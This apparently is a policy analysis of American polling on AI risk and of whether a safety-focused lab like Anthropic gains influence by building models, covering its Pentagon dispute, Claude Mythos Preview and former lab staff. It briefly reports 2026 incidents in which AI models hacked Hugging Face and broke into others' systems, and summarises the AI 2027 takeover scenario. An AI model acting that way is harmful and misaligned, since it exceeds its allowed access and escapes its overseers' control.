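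MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports YouGov polls in which concern about extinction fell after the pause letter, to 36 percent in late 2024. If the letter raised concern, the effect didn't last. Concern rose by six points between March and June 2025, according to YouGov (2025). The book and the superintelligence statement can't have caused that rise, because both came out later.

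The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose 13 points, from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025, while concern about extinction rose by seven points. Fear of extinction is therefore unlikely to be the main reason public opinion of AI worsened.

YouGov's first result may also be somewhat high, since it came from the last of three survey questions and the earlier two could have affected the answers. When YouGov asked about other possible causes of extinction later that month, at least four worried more people than AI did.

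The best check on the overall level of concern is *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), which compared five surveys that asked about AI in different ways. In every survey, more Americans were negative than positive. In Pew's, concerned people outnumbered excited people by more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

Roser used only surveys that recruited people at random and left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. In one opt-in poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3 percent did when Pew asked a random sample the same question. YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, so changes in its results over time are probably more reliable than the percentages themselves.

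The most alarming recent figure is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September, 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That is 30 points higher than YouGov's reading of June 2025, but concern may not have risen that much. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to agree with than YouGov's question about AI causing the end of the human race, and it surveyed people by telephone.

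Respondents also don't seem to have adopted the safety groups' view of the danger. When asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

### Polls that advocates pay for

Some widely quoted figures come from groups that campaign on AI. In August 2023, a YouGov survey found that 76 percent of American voters thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, had commissioned the survey, but a radio station's story, WIOD's *Poll* (2023), credited only YouGov. In its own surveys that year, YouGov found that 43 to 46 percent of adults were concerned about extinction. Both results can be accurate, because someone can think a threat is possible and not worry about it.

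The Future of Life Institute published its own poll in the same month as its superintelligence statement. A majority of respondents thought that companies should never develop expert-level AI, or should do so only after confirming that people could control it (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Just under one in ten wanted development to follow normal business processes or to go as fast as possible.

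Opponents of regulation also commission polls. During the fight over SB 1047, polls commissioned by the bill's supporters found that most Californians favored it, while a poll commissioned by the state's Chamber of Commerce found more opposition than support. The groups described the bill differently, and most respondents knew little about it beyond the description they were given.

Independent polls now support the safety groups' general claim. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted companies to slow down.

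### Experiments on risk messages

An experiment can separate the effect of a message from the effects of other news. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed participants headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasized its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms.

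This is the best evidence that safety groups' messages can change minds. It also partly answers Deborah Raji's worry that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, although she was worried about lawmakers, who don't have time to address all their concerns about AI.

The experiments don't show how much the actual campaigns changed national opinion. That also depends on how many people saw the campaigns' messages, how long the effect lasted, and what people heard from the other side. Suppose a campaign reached a tenth of American adults and made 5 percent of them newly concerned. That would be more than a million people, but national concern would rise by only half a percentage point, well within the margin of error of any poll mentioned here.

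### Jobs and everyday use

Fear for jobs fits the recent changes in public opinion better than safety organizations' campaigns do. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 30 percent of workers were very or somewhat concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete, up from 21 percent a year earlier.

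Young adults, many of whom are looking for their first jobs, have changed their minds the most. In surveys by Gallup (2026), the share of people aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026. Concern about jobs may explain the rise, but this age group also sees a lot of AI-generated content online and may be the main audience for video campaigns.

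Using AI doesn't seem to make people fear it. About one in four adults used chatbots daily in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey (2026) from about the same time, 34 percent of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 47 percent of light users and 46 percent of non-users. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid using it.

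Opinion abroad also suggests that the technology alone doesn't explain American attitudes. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive about AI than negative. People in many of those countries use the same models as Americans. The difference could come from jobs, politics, data centers or the safety campaigns, which have mostly addressed Americans.

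### The incidents and warnings of 2026

The events of summer 2026 come closest to a natural test of whether evidence of danger changes opinion. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July, and reports of other incidents followed. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, and by September 12 Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for a slowdown (Day, 2026, *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*). *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down* (Ruwitch and Martínez, 2026) linked the industry's new caution to the incidents and the resignation.

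Polls taken over the following weeks found widespread fear. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development, not stop it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also suggests that the events had an effect.

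Broader measures of opinion hardly changed. In March, 55 percent of adults told Quinnipiac they expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 53 percent did in September. The share who said AI was advancing too quickly was 63 percent in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 64 percent in September, according to AP-NORC. Those two figures are less comparable, because the pollsters worded the question differently and Pew let people answer that they weren't sure.

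The incidents therefore probably made people more afraid of losing control of AI without making them much more negative about AI in general. Most Americans already wanted slower development before the hacks. Safety groups didn't cause the hacks, but they had warned about loss of control for years, so when it happened, journalists and politicians had an explanation and experts to call. That may have increased the effect of the news, although nobody has measured it.

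The labs' own warnings came so soon after the incidents that the polls can't separate their effects. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes Amodei and Sam Altman supporting a coordinated slowdown and Mark Zuckerberg opposing it. Quinnipiac found that only 24 percent of Americans have at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may still believe a distrusted executive who says his own product is dangerous, since he seems to have little to gain by saying so.

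### Opposition that needs no safety argument

The data center industry lost 40 of 41 local measures in November. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Semafor's report that residents of more than 30 localities in nine states voted for moratoriums, bans and other limits. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and voters in Perry, Ohio, put conditions on large operators seeking tax breaks.

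Opponents of data centers mostly complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Someone can object on these grounds without having heard of AI alignment, and would still object if the models were perfectly safe. The votes are the clearest evidence that opposition to AI can grow without safety groups.

Some voters may have used the measures to object to AI more generally. In an October survey, most Americans said AI was bad for society and most opposed more data centers, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Nobody has established how many voted against a data center because they feared AI itself.

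Safety groups can benefit from this opposition, because a politician who has already criticized data centers risks less by supporting safety rules. But the local measures do little for safety by themselves. A company that can't build in Edgewater can build somewhere else, and a town can't require anyone to test a model. The groups would still have to persuade people who are angry about their electricity bills to care about audits and incident reports.

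### From voters to legislators

Most Americans already say they want AI regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65 percent, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Congress still hasn't passed a safety law for frontier models.

Few people vote on the basis of AI risk. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters that ended in early June. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent listed AI among their two most important issues. A legislator therefore risks few votes by ignoring this concern, but a company that opposes a bill will examine it in detail.

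AI may have mattered more to voters by November. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the industry group Chamber of Progress, noted that AI and data centers ranked last of the five issues in an exit poll, with 23 percent. Merchant, a critic of the industry, replied that 23 percent was very high, but accepts that most voters cared more about the economy and Trump. Both readings of the poll are reasonable, since the number had risen quickly from a low level.

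Politicians also have reasons to go against the majority. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump rejects a slowdown because he thinks it would give China an advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly less than half of adults said competing with China should be a high priority for AI policy, while about eight in ten said the same about keeping AI under human control. But only 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 76 percent of Democrats, so Trump faces less pressure from his own voters than the national figure suggests.

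That difference between the parties may be new. In a YouGov survey (2026) that ended on June 1, 66 percent of Republicans and 71 percent of Democrats said AI was advancing too quickly. The two pollsters use different methods, so the gap may not have widened as much as these figures suggest. If it is widening, safety groups will find it easier to persuade Democrats and harder to keep the bipartisan support they have had in Congress.

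Public opinion affects politicians through elections, because candidates look for issues that will help them win. Democrats ran ads against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, according to an analysis Semafor cited. After the September warnings, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, said the country should "pump the brakes" until it had rules, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). He wanted mandatory safeguards and a testing regime.

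In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party on AI, 23 percent trusted Democrats more, and 21 percent trusted Republicans more. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* quotes the political scientist Matt Levendusky, who sees "real potential rewards to either party" that convinces the public it has the right approach.

Voters who support independent safety standards in the polls haven't said who should set them, which models they should cover, or what should happen to a company that doesn't meet them. The people who draft a bill will decide those details, and both the labs and the safety groups will be able to cite the same polls.

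## What has building gained a safety-minded lab, and what did people who stopped building lose?

No frontier lab has ever stopped building, so nobody can directly test the claim that a developer would do more good for policy by building than by abstaining. The closest evidence is the record of Anthropic, the lab nearest to the argument's ideal developer, and the careers of people who helped build advanced AI and then quit.

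### Anthropic's positions since 2023

Until 2026 Anthropic asked governments for little more than disclosure. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed much stricter rules, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation of aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. According to Anthropic's *Policy*, the company's Advanced AI Framework contains similar proposals and adds government investment in defenses against biological and cyber attacks.

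| Position | Effect on the outcome | Did safety nonprofits want more? | Anthropic's business interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against licensing, 2023 | None visible | Some researchers did | Mixed, since licensing is a burden but can also protect established labs |
| A narrower SB 1047, 2024 | Clear, but the governor vetoed the bill | Yes | Pointed the same way |
| State transparency laws, 2025–26 | Some, probably not decisive | Yes | Pointed the same way, since it already published much of what they require |
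| Against a federal moratorium on state laws, 2025 | Helpful, probably not decisive | No, they agreed | Mostly pointed the other way |
| Tighter chip exports, 2025–26 | Lost twice in 2025, may win in this year's defense bill | Many agreed | Mixed, since controls hold back Chinese rivals but anger Nvidia |
| Binding tests and a power to block releases, 2026 | None yet | Those who want a halt do | Mixed, since the government could block its own models |

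Anthropic had its clearest effect when it asked for a weaker bill. That may have more to do with legislatures than with Anthropic, because a sponsor who needs votes can easily delete a clause that a company dislikes. Anthropic also took positions on the moratorium and on chips that most of the industry opposed, so it doesn't simply follow its commercial interest. But on both issues it either lost or had much more powerful allies.

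Anthropic's account of its own record is somewhat generous. Amodei lists New York's RAISE Act among the laws Anthropic helped to pass, but the company never endorsed the bill the legislature passed, and it welcomed the law only after Governor Hochul had weakened it.

Nonprofits had also asked for outside audits and limits on dangerous releases two years before Anthropic did. In his essay, Amodei thanks Jason Matheny of RAND and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation for comments on drafts. The heads of two organizations without frontier models therefore commented on a lab's policy before the public saw it, though we can't tell from the acknowledgment what either man changed.

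### The charge that Anthropic weakened the rules

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulators. Critics who want stricter rules say instead that the company used its reputation for safety to make modest laws look sufficient. In 2024 Anthropic asked California not to enforce safety standards before a model had caused harm, but two years later it wanted the federal government to be able to stop a model before it harmed anyone.

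Amodei replies that the situation had changed. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law could have created pointless work and missed the real risks. He says Anthropic had this experience with its own safety framework. A rigid list of requirements can direct 95 percent of the effort to things that hardly matter and still omit some of the largest risks. A law is also harder to revise than a company's framework. Transparency would produce the evidence for a better law later.

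This is a good argument against writing specific tests into a statute, but a weaker one against SB 1047, which would have let developers write their own safety protocols. Waiting also had a downside that Amodei partly concedes, since he worries that the first policy steps of 2026 are at least a year behind the technology. If California had begun auditing labs earlier, officials would have had some practice by the time models started breaking into other organizations' systems. But Newsom vetoed even the narrower bill, so Anthropic's amendments can't be the reason it didn't become law. At most, they gave later bills a weaker starting point.

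### What Claude Mythos Preview brought

Anthropic has received far more attention from officials for its models than for its policy papers. In spring 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems, browsers and other software. It gave the model only to selected banks and other institutions so that they could fix their systems first.

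*The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that in April the Federal Reserve and the Treasury called the heads of the largest American banks to an extraordinary meeting to warn them about the model. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) relays second-hand, anonymous accounts of round-the-clock alarm among senior officials. A private company was deciding which institutions could examine a threat to the financial system, and the Fed then went at least three months without access to the model.

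No nonprofit's report on AI has caused a comparable reaction. But officials were responding to what the model could do, and any lab with an equally capable model could have alarmed them. Rivals were not far behind. Albergotti and Smith (2026) report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that OpenAI began a limited release of a new model on June 26, the same day the government allowed some American companies to use a newer Mythos model. Without Anthropic, the alarm would probably have come some months later. The safety-minded lab's contribution may have been to hold the model back and warn people, which a more careless developer might not have done.

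The attention also brought government control. In June Anthropic had to suspend two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the crackdown to a phone call from Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic met Commerce Department officials on June 15 amid accusations of recklessness, while more than 100 cybersecurity experts called on the government to reverse course.

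Trump soon relented and said the company had "behaved very responsibly," PYMNTS reported in *White House Says Anthropic No Longer Security Threat* (2026). The restrictions were gone by June 30, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. The government had kept a model off the market without the law that Amodei wanted. His proposal includes protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, and the June suspension illustrates why a lab would ask for them.

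### The dispute with the Pentagon

Less than two months before the bank meeting, the administration had tried to shut Anthropic out of all government work. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

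Anthropic's terms for the military barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. The company could not enforce these limits technically or see directly how the military used Claude. Even so, its contract restricted what the Pentagon was supposed to do with AI, a kind of influence no nonprofit has.

This arrangement lasted only as long as the Pentagon agreed to it. In fall 2025, officials demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance, because it thought Claude was not reliable enough for the first and that the law on the second did not account for AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but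 said that many other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from defense work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI quickly reached an agreement with the Pentagon, reportedly without the constraints Anthropic had sought.

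Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the results conflict:

- On August 27 a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, which officials had written after taking two of the three actions it was supposed to justify.
- On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by 2 to 1, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing authorized national security work.

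The Pentagon's supporters have a serious argument apart from the retaliation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the Trump-allied think tank America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. But he argues that the military can't plan around a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of something the military depends on.

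Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear its case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree. But in September the Pentagon was already about to finish moving its classified work to other companies' models, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. By early October it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The company lost the contract and, with it, any say in how the military uses AI.

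Anthropic kept its access to the government outside the Pentagon. The California judge noted that the government was still discussing Mythos with the company. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration divided over Anthropic and reports that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist in early September despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Amodei signed the White House accord four days after the appeals court ruled against him. Emil Michael, who wrote the four-page memo, is now a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord.

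The dispute counts against the idea that a frontier model makes a company too important to push around. Hegseth could punish Anthropic because he had other suppliers. A nonprofit that criticized the Pentagon would have had no contract to lose. Outside groups including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute filed briefs supporting the company, as did technology trade associations and employees of OpenAI and Google.

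### Do building and advocacy get in each other's way?

A few months before the dispute, Leicht argued that the roles Anthropic was trying to play had become incompatible. It builds frontier models, informs the public about what AI is doing, campaigns for particular laws, and keeps a greater distance from the Trump administration than its competitors do. He considers each role defensible but thinks they undermine one another.

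Advocacy makes the information less credible. If a company wants a law and says its data show a danger, opponents of the law will suspect that it chose the most frightening data. The company then has a reason to publish something more alarming, which opponents also discount. Leicht doubts that Anthropic exaggerates, but thinks the suspicion damages its credibility anyway. Distance from the administration also hurts the company, because the administration influences exports, data centers and government contracts, and because opponents can dismiss the company's proposals as partisan.

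Leicht thinks Anthropic should do less politics and concentrate on being a trusted source, since almost nobody else has the data. He also expects its endorsements to matter less as AI becomes a more partisan issue, and guesses that the audience for a "slightly more thoughtful tech company" is perhaps five Democratic senators.

Events have supported part of Leicht's argument. He wrote that Anthropic had not yet lost government contracts over its distance from the administration, and it began losing them within months. He also predicted that the politics would get uglier if the company funded Public First, which it later did. But the Treasury and the Fed believed Anthropic about Mythos in April, while another department was calling the company a security risk. One reason may be that engineers can check a security flaw for themselves. They can't check a claim that future models might escape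 human control, so the discount Leicht describes may be largest for the risks that worry safety groups most.

If Leicht is right, a safety-minded lab mainly contributes evidence to policy, and others can do the lobbying. Anthropic has chosen differently, with Amodei promising "substantial financial backing" for the company's proposals on model testing and job losses.

### OpenAI's change of position

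OpenAI also began with safety as its stated purpose, and it has changed its policy positions more than once. Sam Altman asked Congress for AI licensing in 2023, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the next year. In March 2025 it asked the White House to override state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That May, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

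Its methods also became more aggressive. While California was debating SB 53, OpenAI served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small nonprofit that co-sponsored the bill. Calvin said OpenAI demanded his private messages about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk, who was suing the company, was behind its critics. Whatever the motive, Encode had to deal with OpenAI's lawyers while the bill was still being debated.

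OpenAI began asking for binding rules again in 2026, the year its models hacked Hugging Face and a federal law started to look more likely. It may have changed its position out of conviction, or because it wanted to influence rules it could no longer avoid.

OpenAI's employees had some influence. They pressed Greg Brockman to withdraw his political donation in a way no outside group could have, but their objections did not keep OpenAI from opposing the California bills. People who helped start a safety-minded lab to gain influence created OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so good intentions at the founding are a poor guide to how a lab will lobby ten years later.

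### Hinton, Kokotajlo and Leahy

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, left Google in May 2023, aged 75, after a decade there. He said he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without having to consider how his words affected the company. He has since become one of the best-known voices on AI risk. In 2024 he won a Nobel Prize and told the BBC that people in Downing Street had consulted him and that he had recommended a universal basic income.

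After leaving Google, Hinton gained a bigger audience and kept his access to governments. His policy results look much like those of other outsiders. Britain hasn't adopted the basic income he recommended, and the state bills he supported either failed or became law in weaker forms. He presumably lost access to Google's unreleased work, though his warnings rarely depend on inside information.

Daniel Kokotajlo had much less fame to rely on. He worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, when he quit because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI wanted departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Kokotajlo refused, even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After the press revealed these terms, OpenAI dropped them and let former employees keep their shares.

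That June he and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published a letter demanding the right to warn the public. The earliest version of SB 53 was about protecting whistleblowers, and his case was one of the best-known examples of why insiders might need that protection. Nobody has shown that his case led Wiener to write the bill.

In April 2025 Kokotajlo's small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, which he wrote with four co-authors. It is a month-by-month scenario in which an American company automates its own research, AI quickly surpasses people, and the United States and China race to stay ahead. In one of its two endings, the company keeps racing and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control.

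The following month, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's long document about the loss of human control and worried about such risks. Few lobbyists get a vice president to read something like that. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it had to, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Sixteen months later, he was praising cooperation with AI companies over regulating them. Kokotajlo had reached the vice president but had not visibly changed the government's policy.

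Connor Leahy does not fit this group well, because he never worked on a frontier model. He co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that released some of the largest freely available language models of 2021 and 2022. He then started Conjecture, a London company that works on making AI controllable, and became a prominent campaigner for stopping the race to superintelligence. The British government invited Conjecture to the Bletchley summit and listed it under industry. Andrea Miotti, who ran policy at Conjecture, later founded ControlAI, which briefs British lawmakers one at a time.

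Leahy gained access to policy discussions with a company far smaller than Anthropic. Having built something may have helped him, but he didn't need to have built a frontier model. It is harder to find anything he lost, since he never had a large lab's money or inside knowledge to give up.

### Did they need to build first?

Defenders of building can answer that officials listened to these people only because of what they had done before. This argument has considerable merit. Newspapers introduce Hinton as a "godfather of AI" and Kokotajlo as a former OpenAI researcher. Before he joined OpenAI, Kokotajlo had published a similar forecast of the years up to 2026, which impressed other people in AI safety but reached almost nobody in government. ChatGPT had made the subject more newsworthy by 2025, however, so his time at OpenAI can't explain all of the difference in reception.

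Scientific reputation seems to have mattered more than employment at a lab to the influence of Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They shared a Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for the same line of research. Hinton spent ten years at Google, while Bengio stayed at a university. Bengio went on to lead the International AI Safety Report and a working group on the European Code of Practice, which gave him more formal influence than Hinton has had. But a reputation like theirs is rare and no easier to acquire than a job at OpenAI.

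The objection also gives a young researcher with no reputation some reason to spend a few years at a lab before moving to policy, but not to stay there. Anthropic has already built frontier models, so if past work earns a hearing, the company would keep some of its standing after it stopped building them.

The other problem is that these cases are famous because they went well. Downing Street doesn't contact most people who leave labs, and someone who left on principle and then had no influence wouldn't appear in an account like this one. Less famous leavers provide some evidence, but they also succeeded. William Saunders, who signed the same letter as Kokotajlo, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024, and Paul Christiano went from OpenAI to a nonprofit and then to the US government's AI Safety Institute. A fair test, which nobody seems to have published, would list everyone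 who left a lab's safety team in a given year and compare their later influence with that of similar colleagues who stayed.

Even a good study of individuals would be weak evidence about a company that stopped building, because a company would have assets that no single employee can take. Anthropic could keep its money and many of its staff, and for a while it would still own a model close to the frontier. That model would soon fall behind, since OpenAI had a comparable one within months of Mythos Preview. A lab that stopped would then know less about the newest systems than its former rivals did, and would need their permission to examine them.
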